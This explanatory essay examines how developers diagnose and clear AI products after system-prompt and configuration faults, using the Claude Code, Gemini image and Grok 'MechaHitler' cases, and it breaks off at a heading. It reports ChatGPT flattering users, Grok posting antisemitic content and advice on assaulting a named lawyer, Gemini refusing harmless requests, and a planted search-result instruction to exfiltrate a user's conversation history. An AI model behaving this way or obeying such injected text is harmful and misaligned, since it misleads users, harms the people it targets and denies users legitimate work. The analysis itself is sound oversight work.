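# Returning an AI product to service after a fault in its system prompt or configuration

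## What a deployed AI product consists of, and what clearing it means

A chatbot, a coding assistant or an image generator is a trained AI model wrapped in ordinary software. The model's *weights* are numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *configuration* is everything else in the product that shapes the output: standing instructions, software that rewrites the user's request, retrieved documents, filters, the routing of requests to servers, sampling settings and serving code. A developer can change any part of the configuration without retraining the model.

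When an AI product misbehaves in public, its developer may take part of it offline. Google did this in 2024 with Gemini's generation of images of people, and xAI did it in July 2025 with Grok's text replies on X, after the chatbot had posted antisemitic messages. The developer may instead repair the product while it keeps running, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter its users. Sometimes the developer adds that the model's weights did not cause the problem. How would anyone establish that, and even if it is true, what evidence justifies returning the product to service?

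Users interact with a model only in combination with other components, and policy documents already distinguish the model from the whole product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) applies the OECD's definition piece by piece. Weights are part of the model, but stored system prompts and retrieval databases are not, because they do not consist of trained parameters.

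### One message through a chatbot

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the software places before the user's message. In a figure reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of how users regard these instructions, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game last night, and the system prompt tells the model that it is a chatbot with a search tool. If the system prompt and the user's message conflict, the system prompt is meant to prevail.

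Some products also rewrite the request at this point. An image generator may expand a few words into a long description, so the model works from text the user never wrote.

In the example, the model first outputs a search command. The software runs the search and appends the results to the text so far. One result gives the score, but another contains a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. Retrieval therefore brings in text that the developer did not write and can only partly control.

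The weights then process everything assembled so far and produce a probability for each candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling code picks one of the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how likely the code is to pick a less probable candidate; at zero, the code should always pick the most probable. Another setting, top-p, keeps the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and drops the others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives typical thresholds of 0.99 or 0.999. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three, which total 0.995, and drops the last. Because the code picks randomly among the remaining candidates, the same weights and input can produce different replies.

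The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. An output filter may then block or replace the reply. If the reply passes, the user reads that the 76ers won 121–105.

The same model is usually available through several routes, or *surfaces*, such as an app, a social-media account or an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests). The configuration can differ on each. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Even on one surface, there may be no single text to inspect. *Arbiter* (2026), which compares the prompts of three coding assistants, found that Google's Gemini CLI assembles its prompt at run time from code, with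 switches that include or omit sections. The researchers had to write their own program to produce a complete copy.

### Where a change can enter, and how fast

The system prompt is the quickest layer to change because it only takes a text edit. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits made to one of Grok's prompts on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. Changing the weights is slower, even when the developer has stored the old ones. After an April 2025 update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

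Anthropic has published dates for six configuration faults, three in its 2025 postmortem and three in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which is about its coding assistant. The table lists them alongside the GPT-4o case.

| Layer | What changed | Went live | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Limits on the length of Claude Code's replies | 16 April 2026 | Reverted 20 April |
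| Default setting | Claude Code's reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | Reversed 7 April |
| Conversation history | After an idle hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Fixed 10 April |
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed 4 September, rollout complete 18 September |
| Server settings | Tokens that should be rare received high probabilities | 25 August 2025 | Rolled back 2 September |
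| Sampling code | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | 25–26 August 2025 | Rollbacks from 4 September |
| Weights | New training of GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April |

Only the GPT-4o row involves new weights. The configuration faults lasted between four days and about six weeks, so a layer that a developer can edit in minutes may stay broken for weeks.

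The repairs are also of two kinds. A *rollback* restores exactly the configuration that ran before the incident. A *forward fix* repairs the fault with a configuration that has not run before, as Anthropic's corrected routing logic did. The difference matters for testing because a forward fix can cause a fault of its own. In the sampling row, for example, Anthropic had installed a workaround in December 2024 for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix what it believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. Strict rollbacks may also be rarer than the term suggests. Anthropic withdrew the length limits in a new release of Claude Code, which need not have matched the old release otherwise.

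### What system prompts contain

Because developers keep most system prompts private, research on them relies heavily on leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), the broadest recent survey, combines four community collections into 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 after merging near-duplicates. Only 31 of the 407 are official publications, all from Anthropic. People outside the companies extracted or reconstructed the other 376.

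The researchers split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks and used a simple program to assign each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best. About 58% of the words fell under tools and protocols, such as how to call a search function, when to edit a file, or what form a command must take. Formatting and style accounted for 12.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. Emphatic rules, which use words such as "never" or "critical", were also more often about tool use (639) than harmful content (56).

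These figures indicate a direction more than a precise amount. Patsakis and colleagues checked the program's labels on 48 blocks and found 35 correct, including only four of six for tools and four of six for safety. The leaks are also a weakness, because 341 of the files have no duplicate in another collection to corroborate them. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of prompts from similar sources, adds that such collections may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

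The corpus includes both a published and a leaked prompt for five Claude models, so the leaks can be compared with official text. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, of which 34.5% concerned safety. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety and 57.2% on tools. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the published text; in the fifth, it contained 38%. If the leaks are roughly faithful, someone who reads only the published prompt sees a small part of the whole, with an unusually high share of text about safety.

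The researchers acknowledge that word counts do not measure influence, and they did not test whether differences between prompts change behaviour. The Claude Code case suggests that routine operational instructions can matter a good deal. The instruction that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. It did not mention safety or values, yet one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

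The text also keeps changing. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed at each revision across twelve published prompts for Claude's Sonnet models (a replaced word counts twice). Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of what their system prompts do.

### The same weights in a different product

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses the behaviour of a deployed product as *B = f(M, S, C)*, where *M* is the weights, *S* is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and *C* is the context, such as who the users are and who supervises them. The product's behaviour can therefore change while the weights stay the same. The paper gives the example of two clinical assistants that no test of the bare model could tell apart, because their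 weights are identical. One returns the model's first response to a question, while the other makes the model ask about history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

That is a thought experiment, but *Augur* (2026) reports measurements from a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes. Three sets of weights were run on the same 11 cases under two prompts. With the tool's deployed prompt, the models got between six and eight cases right. With a generic prompt, accuracy collapsed because the models proposed actions outside the five permitted ones, and one model fell from 73% to zero. Eleven cases is a very small sample. Some of the failures were in the format of the answers rather than the judgement behind them, but a product that returns unusable answers is still broken.

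The serving route can affect a model's output even when the request stays the same. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports how much seven models varied between repeated runs on 70 prompts. Through Anthropic's own API, Claude Haiku 4.5's full output changed on 31 prompts and its final label on 4. Through Amazon's Bedrock service, with the same model version and settings, the full output changed on 2 prompts and the label on none. The difference in labels could be chance (p = 0.125), but the difference in full outputs is very unlikely to be. No such difference between routes was detected for the other six models.

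*IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, lists ways a route can change what the same weights appear able to do, including limits on reply length and lower numerical precision. It reports finding no documented case of a benchmark in which a limit of the route was mistaken for a limit of the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host the same openly available models, but more on speed, price and context length than on what the models write.

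A statement that the weights were unchanged therefore covers only one input to the function. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the faults of spring 2026 had not affected the API or the weights. Anthropic wrote that its API and inference layer were unaffected, and did not mention weights. Both statements may well be right, but people who used Claude Code in those weeks still had a worse product.

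### Locating the fault and clearing the product

The *locus of the fault* is the layer whose change caused the incident: the weights, the configuration, or the two in combination. Developers can misidentify it at first. During the GPT-4o episode, Willison (2025) recorded on 29 April, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, that an OpenAI employee had attributed the model's flattery to a system message with unintended effects. Three days later, OpenAI tentatively attributed it to training, where several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have combined to make the model flatter users.

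One way to find the source of a fault is *ablation*, which means removing or changing one component at a time to see which one produces the fault. Anthropic did this with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt. Ablation can identify the change that triggered the incident, but it does not show that the weights are free of the *disposition* involved, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain inputs. A bad prompt may bring out a tendency that was dormant under the old prompt, and restoring the old prompt does not remove that tendency.

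*Clearing* is the decision that a paused or repaired product may return to service. The usual evidence is a *behavioural retest*, in which testers run inputs through the repaired product and judge only its outputs. Many of those inputs may come from a *regression suite*, a fixed set that the developer reruns after every change and compares with earlier results. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A regression suite mostly serves verification and can miss harm that nobody thought to specify. Anthropic tested Claude Code's length limits internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression.

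There are three answers to the question of what evidence is enough:

- Retest the repaired product, and return it to service if it behaves acceptably on a well-chosen set of inputs.
- Examine the model as well, because the weights may still hold the disposition that the faulty configuration brought out.
- Examine the process that let the change through, because the same process will otherwise pass the next faulty change.

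A developer can act on more than one of them. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, continue its ablations, and gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. These measures combine retesting with changes to the process. Anthropic reported no separate examination of the weights, and it had little obvious reason to make one because it had traced all three faults to the product around the model.

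## The Gemini image pause of 2024 and its return with a new model

In the Claude Code case, Anthropic named and dated three changes. Google published much less about an earlier and far more public failure, in which its Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 and restored it six months later with a different image model.

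### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024, a few days before renaming it from Bard to Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The chatbot passed each image request to Imagen 2, a separate image model with its own weights.

Around 20 February, users on X began sharing Gemini images that made no historical sense. In one viral post, which The Washington Post (2024) described, a request for a portrait of an American founding father returned a Native American man, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. Other users complained that they could not get Gemini to draw a white man. On 21 February Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised to "further tune" it for historical subjects. The next day Google paused images of people and said it would release an improved version soon. *Google halts Gemini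 AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes both statements. The pause may at first have gone further than Google announced. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that Gemini refused to generate any image on the morning of the pause.

Gemini's text answers stayed online, although some had drawn ridicule too. When a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, the chatbot replied that it was difficult to say. Within days it was giving a direct answer about Stalin, and Google appeared to have fixed that reply, according to Michigan Public (2024).

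It is unclear how often the image fault occurred. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the viral images. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a few other ordinary subjects, and the results included white people. Google never published a failure rate for the original feature, so there is no baseline for judging the repair.

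### Google's account of the cause

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the fullest official explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the Gemini app is separate from Google's search engine and from "our underlying AI models", and he gave two causes. Google had tuned the image feature to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

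This places the fault somewhere near the app, but Raghavan did not claim that the weights were sound. "Tuning" can mean either further training or adjusting instructions and settings. "The model" in the second cause could be Imagen 2, the chat model in front of it, or (loosely) the whole feature. If the model became more cautious over time, someone had retrained it or changed something around it, but Raghavan did not say which. He never mentioned a system prompt or the rewriting of users' requests. AP called the account a "partial explanation", which seems fair.

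The two causes may lie in different parts of the system. A rule that adds ethnicities to requests would explain the images of the founding fathers but would not obviously explain the refusals. When AP tested Gemini on the day of Raghavan's post, it declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. An instruction about sensitive topics, a filter, or a tendency to refuse that the chat model learned in training could have caused those refusals.

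Other Google leaders added little about the mechanism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported. His explanation concerns the release process and doesn't identify which layer was at fault.

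### Did the app rewrite users' requests?

Most commentators believed that Gemini was adding diversity terms to requests before Imagen 2 received them. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations, both involving steps applied after training. The software might add terms to the prompt, changing "portrait of a chef" to "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might generate, for example, ten images, rank those with darker skin higher, and show only the top four. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

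About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, posted a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it used for image requests, and he observed that the rewritten requests explicitly mentioned ethnicities (Maginative, *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*). A user on X later claimed to have obtained a similar description. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) found that description consistent with how system prompts work, but wrote only that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms. Chatbots can invent instructions when users ask for them, so a single extraction is weak evidence. Gostev's deserves somewhat more weight because he posted it before the controversy gave people a reason to look for this particular rule.

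A second kind of evidence comes from comparing Gemini with ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that similar requests for people in medieval England produced historically accurate pictures in ImageFX. The contrast suggests that the fault was in Gemini's configuration, but this was one reporter's informal trial, with no counts. ImageFX also had its own configuration, and nobody confirmed that the two products ran the same version of Imagen 2.

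Google's later measurements of the bare model are more persuasive, although Google did not publish them for this purpose. *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024) reports a test in which Google's models drew 140 professions, with 100 images for each. In Imagen 2's images, 71% of the people had skin in the three lightest shades of a ten-shade scale, and almost none had skin in the two darkest. The model's own bias was therefore the opposite of the app's fault, so something around the model was probably pushing the app's images strongly the other way.

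The same figures make Mitchell's second possibility less likely. If only 29% of images fall outside the lightest group, ten candidates would contain about three such images, too few to fill four places. The number would presumably be even lower for founding fathers. This estimate is rough, because skin tone is not ethnicity and the system might have generated more than ten candidates, but adding terms to prompts would explain the viral images better.

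Precedent supports the same conclusion. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it was applying a system-level technique to make DALL-E's images of people more diverse, and Ars Technica noticed a similar principle in Meta's image generator in December 2023. Meta's product, which ran on different weights, drew the same complaint about racially diverse founding fathers, according to Brookings. The journalist Casey Newton treated the rewriting in Gemini as established in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, where he advertised a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". The wording is Newton's, so it is not quite an admission by Google.

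The most detailed description comes from unnamed insiders in Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published in Pirate Wires on 4 March 2024. Solana reported that the chatbot sent image requests to a smaller language model that only rewrote them. A request for an auto mechanic might become several requests, each specifying a different ethnicity. Google had supposedly trained this rewriter with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, on examples that a third model had produced under a long diversity instruction. Pirate Wires was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Solana's account needs corroboration, which is hard to get because his sources are anonymous.

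If he is right, however, it is harder to say whether the fault lay in a model or in the configuration. The rewriter was part of the configuration around Imagen 2, but it would also have been a trained model with faulty behaviour in its weights. Raghavan's word "tuning" would then be literally accurate, and Google could truthfully have said that Imagen 2 was not at fault while still needing to retrain the rewriter. The sources for this account also claimed that the Gemini team had been warned about the problem before launch. That is hard to reconcile with Brin's explanation, because more testing would not have helped unless someone acted on the results.

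The app very likely rewrote requests. It is still unclear whether it used written instructions or a trained rewriter to do so, and what caused the refusals.

### The return in August

Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) quotes Hassabis as hoping, on 26 February 2024, to have the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Google announced its return on 28 August, as reported that day in Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). That was 188 days after the pause and 26 weeks after Hassabis's estimate. If "a few weeks" means three or four, the return took at least six times as long as he had hoped.

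Google did not explain the delay. The repair may have been harder than it looked in February. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer during the week of the pause that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. Google may also have been waiting for its next image model.

Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the return. Google's announcement of the return, *New in Gemini*, listed technical improvements to the product, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises (in which testers try to provoke failures) and clear product principles. It described none of them in detail. Dave Citron, a senior director of product management for Gemini, wrote the announcement, according to Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People*.

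Google restored the generation of images of people in stages. Imagen 3, the new model, went to Gemini users in all languages, but at first only paying subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans could generate images of people, starting in English. Google called this an early access version and planned to extend it to more users and languages. Gemini would not create photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Citron warned that some images would still be imperfect and said Google would keep listening to early users.

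A staged return limits how many people a remaining fault can affect, and it lets the developer see how the product handles real requests that no test set contains. But Google published no criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the expansion.

### What the published tests measured

Google's announcement contained no test results, thresholds or error rates for images of people. The Imagen 3 Team's technical report, dated August 2024 with some updates from December, gives figures for the models themselves. The first five rows below come from the test of 140 professions, and the last three from a separate set of generic requests for people.

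| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 (lightest) | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 (darkest) | 0% | 0.3% |
| People perceived as feminine, where gender was clear | 30% | 36% |
| Prompts whose images all showed one perceived gender | 50% | 15% |
| Prompts whose images all fell in one skin-tone group | 26% | 20% |
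| Prompts whose images all fell in one age group | 36% | 26% |

Imagen 3 produced more variety than its predecessor on every row. But Google's embarrassment in February had come from the app adding variety where it did not belong. A feature that inserted random ethnicities into every request, including requests for Vikings, would score very well on these measures. The results show that the new model needed less outside correction, which is useful, but not that the app had stopped making corrections where it shouldn't.

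One test did address the original fault. Evaluators outside the model's development team looked for mismatches between the images and any group that a prompt named or implied, including historical groups. They found that the model "matched user expected behavior". The *Imagen 3* report does not give the number of prompts, a failure rate or a result for Imagen 2 on the same test. Red-teamers also searched for historical inaccuracies, but the report gives no counts. It also gives no rate for wrongful refusals, the second fault that Raghavan described.

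All of these tests covered only the model. The team cautioned that products built on Imagen 3 might perform differently and noted that Google runs separate safety evaluations within specific applications. If the fault lay in the Gemini app, those evaluations mattered most for deciding whether it was ready to return, but Google did not publish their results.

### Two changes at once

Google paused the feature when it ran on Imagen 2 and brought it back on Imagen 3. It also changed other parts of the product. Google attributed the better images of people partly to AI-written captions meant to increase the variety of concepts in the training data, according to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google Claims It Fixed Gemini’s “Degenerate” People* (2024). Google did not say whether the app still rewrote requests in August.

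Separating the effects of the weights and the configuration would require comparing four combinations. The old weights with the old configuration produced the incident, and the new weights with the new configuration went back into service. Testing the old weights with the new configuration would show whether repairing the app was enough. Testing the new weights with the old configuration would show whether Imagen 3 would also have drawn diverse Vikings under the app's old instructions. I expect it would, since the developers trained it to follow detailed prompts closely, but Google published neither test.

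Ars Technica suggested at the time that Google could change the instructions so that the software added no diversity terms to historical subjects. This would have been a forward fix to the app alone, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A rollback was hardly possible, because the feature was only three weeks old and Gostev had seen the rewriting within its first days. Switching the rewriting off would have exposed Imagen 2's own tendency to depict people with lighter skin, which the rewriting was presumably meant to hide.

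The Gemini case is therefore weak evidence about clearing a product to return to service when its weights stay the same. It does not show that such a product needs new weights either, since Imagen 3 was a general upgrade that Google had planned to bring to Gemini for all kinds of images. Outsiders now have little chance of gathering the missing evidence through their own experiments, because Google Cloud's *Imagen 3* page lists a discontinuation date of 30 June 2026 even for a later version of the model, released in January 2025.

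## The Grok episode of July 2025 as xAI explained it

Google never said which part of Gemini had failed, but xAI gave a much more specific explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. It gave the hour when a faulty change went live, published the instructions the change had added to Grok's prompt, and blamed three of them. It wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI restored Grok on X a little over three days after switching it off, whereas Google took six months to restore Gemini's images of people.

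### From the announcement to the return

X users can tag @grok in a post, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. In June it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Two weeks later he announced an improved Grok.

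The table gives the sequence in Pacific time. The hours for the faulty update and the shutdown are xAI's own.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI publishes a rewritten system prompt for Grok |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | An update to the code around the model goes live |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate |
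| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables @grok on X |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | Grok's account posts a first official response |
| 8 July, night | xAI deletes a line about "politically incorrect" claims from the published prompt |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Night of 11–12 July | xAI posts its full explanation, and Grok resumes at about the same time |

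During those 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to left-wing activism. Sixteen members of Congress wrote in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. Grok also advised users on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assaulting him.

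Many users were trying to get pro-Nazi replies from Grok. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the chatbot into recommending a second Holocaust. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

### Eleven old instructions, three culprits

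A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces nearly all of xAI's explanation. The update of 7 July changed code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. That code began to append eleven instructions that xAI had deprecated but evidently not deleted. Most were mundane. Grok was to reply in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and make no promises to users.

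xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on this text and found three lines responsible:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should take in the tone, context and language of a post and mirror them in its answer.
- It should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

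According to xAI, the instruction to be engaging led the model to set aside its "core values" in some threads and give unethical opinions to engage the user. The instruction about tone made it prioritize consistency with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. xAI said the instructions together also made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech. xAI did not separately explain the effect of the line about political correctness, which presumably removed a reason to hold back.

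One exchange shows how this could work. A troll account using a Jewish name had gloated about children who died in a flood in Texas. A user asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Grok would ordinarily treat the thread only as material to assess, but the appended instructions also had it match the thread's tone. Its answer then became part of the thread, so the next person to tag Grok would give it both a hateful post and its own endorsement of that post. If Grok kept matching the tone, its replies could get worse with each turn.

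The mechanism is plausible and fits the goading that reporters described. It also explains how such prompt lines could once have looked harmless, since matching the tone of a thread about baseball does no damage. It fits the unprompted Nazi references less well, unless the posts Grok was answering already leaned that way. Screenshots cannot settle this because they may not show the full input. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *No, Grok, No* that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

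### What the ablation claim leaves out

xAI released no data from its ablations. The simplest version of the experiment would compare the full set of eleven lines, the prompt with none of them, and eleven variants that each lack one line. That makes 13 conditions. Because sampling is random, each condition needs repeated runs on the same threads, and someone has to decide which replies count as failures. xAI gave no number of threads or runs, no scoring rule and no failure rate for any condition.

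Without those figures, "responsible" could mean several things. Any one of the three lines may have been enough to produce the behaviour, in which case a future instruction to be more engaging might bring it back. Or the behaviour may have needed all three together, so that removing any one would have prevented most of it. Deleting all three, as xAI did, works in both cases, but the risk from later prompts is greater in the first.

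The experiments' results also depend on what else was in the prompt. xAI had rewritten Grok's main prompt the day before the faulty update. If the researchers tested the old lines only with that new prompt, they identified lines that caused the problem in combination with it. The same lines might have had little effect with the June prompt. xAI described its search as one for language "in the instructions" and did not report testing the main prompt.

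The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is similarly vague. It may mean only that the change was in other software, which xAI could establish from its own code history. Or it may mean that the model's weights contributed nothing to the outcome, which ablating the prompt cannot show. Outsiders soon disputed whether a prompt alone could have caused Grok's behavior. One expert in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was more likely.

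### The account against the record

One piece of outside evidence supports xAI's explanation. On 9 July, Mowshowitz wrote that all reports so far had Grok behaving normally in its private tab, where only the user reads the replies. xAI also stated that no other service using its models was affected. If the public and private versions ran the same weights, the difference must have come from the public version's configuration or use.

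Nobody outside xAI confirmed that the two versions matched. People also used the public and private versions differently. A private chat has no thread of strangers' posts to influence the model's replies, and it is less appealing to trolls who want a public spectacle. A fair comparison would have put the triggering threads into the private version, and I know of no outsider who published one.

Other parts of the record fit xAI's explanation less well, because some objectionable replies seem to be older than the update. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. A user who saw it remarked that the published prompts had not changed. If she was right, the exchange took place before xAI published the rewrite of 6 July, and so at least a day before the faulty code went live. Mowshowitz also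 reproduces replies claiming that Jewish executives spread subversive themes in Hollywood, and he places these before the worst outbreak.

These replies were milder than those of 8 July and do not refute xAI's account of that day, but they suggest that something had already moved Grok in the same direction. The update Musk announced on 4 July is an obvious candidate, but xAI never said whether the "improved" Grok had new weights, a new prompt or different sources. The claim that the model was not involved is hard to assess without knowing whether xAI had retrained it that week.

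xAI's first response, on the afternoon of 8 July, also pointed in another direction. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes most of it. xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and that feedback from users let it quickly "update the model". The complete sentence, which Mowshowitz gives, adds "where training could be improved". Taken literally, this describes an output filter and a change to the weights. The explanation three days later mentions neither.

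The earlier text may have been a hurried reply. xAI posted it less than an hour after the shutdown, too soon to have investigated much, and its sentence about training reads more like a general boast than a diagnosis. Grok's own output, which at around 3 PM that day attributed the fault to "an earlier model iteration", deserves even less weight because a chatbot can't reliably identify which version produced a post.

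Musk's remarks only partly agree with the official account. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he said on 9 July that Grok had been too eager to please, and that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. But on 12 July he posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. He wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and that the next foundation model should be much better. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

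Musk's comment and xAI's account could both be true. He was writing about how hard it is to avoid both left-wing bias and "MechaHitler", which is a broader aim than preventing a repeat of 8 July. A faulty prompt could have set off the incident while the weights also contained material he disliked. Still, Musk, who owns the company, said the trained model was part of his problem, within a day of xAI's statement that the cause lay elsewhere.

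### The prompt that outsiders could read

xAI had published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub since May 2025, and outsiders looked there first and found the rewrite of 6 July. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

At first, two instructions in Grok's new prompt seemed to be the cause. Early on 8 July, before the shutdown, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cited Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed Grok's political shift to the new prompt. On 10 July, the developer Simon Willison wrote that his best guess at the root of the antisemitic replies was the same two instructions (collected in *14 posts tagged "grok"*). xAI may have suspected them at first too, because it deleted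 the "politically incorrect" line on the night of the shutdown.

Two days after Willison's guess, xAI blamed three other lines. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for one of them, about offending people who are politically correct, and did not find it. Either careful readers had suspected the wrong line because they relied on the repository, or the line they suspected also contributed and xAI did not say so.

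The oldest published Grok prompts provide a partial check on xAI's account. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the prompts xAI released on 16 May. It contains none of the three operative lines, but it does contain other parts of the appended text. The passage that begins "You are extremely skeptical" appears word for word in the prompt for the X chatbot, and the instruction to avoid "stating the obvious or simple reactions" comes from a separate feature that explains posts. The block of 7 July therefore closely resembled Grok prompts from the spring, which makes it more believable that the text was old, as xAI claimed, and not written by an employee that week.

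It does not show when the block was last in use. If Grok on X ran with it after 16 May, xAI had failed to publish a live prompt. If xAI had retired it before then, xAI broke no promise by leaving it out, but a code change could still send the model old text that was not in the public record.

The May prompt also told the model to treat its search results as a first pass, and added that they "are NOT your beliefs". Wyatt Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that a large change two days before the incident had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. If this warning was among them, Grok lost an instruction not to treat other people's posts as its own beliefs just before it gained one to reflect their tone. One would expect that combination to make the chatbot "susceptible to existing X user posts", as xAI described it, but xAI's explanation covers only the added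 instruction about tone.

Willison concluded that publishing prompts by hand was not enough and that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would help, but it might not have exposed this fault. The upstream code added the block to the prompt, so an up-to-date copy of the main prompt file could still have omitted it. Outsiders would have needed to see the assembled text that the model received.

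### What xAI did before switching Grok back on

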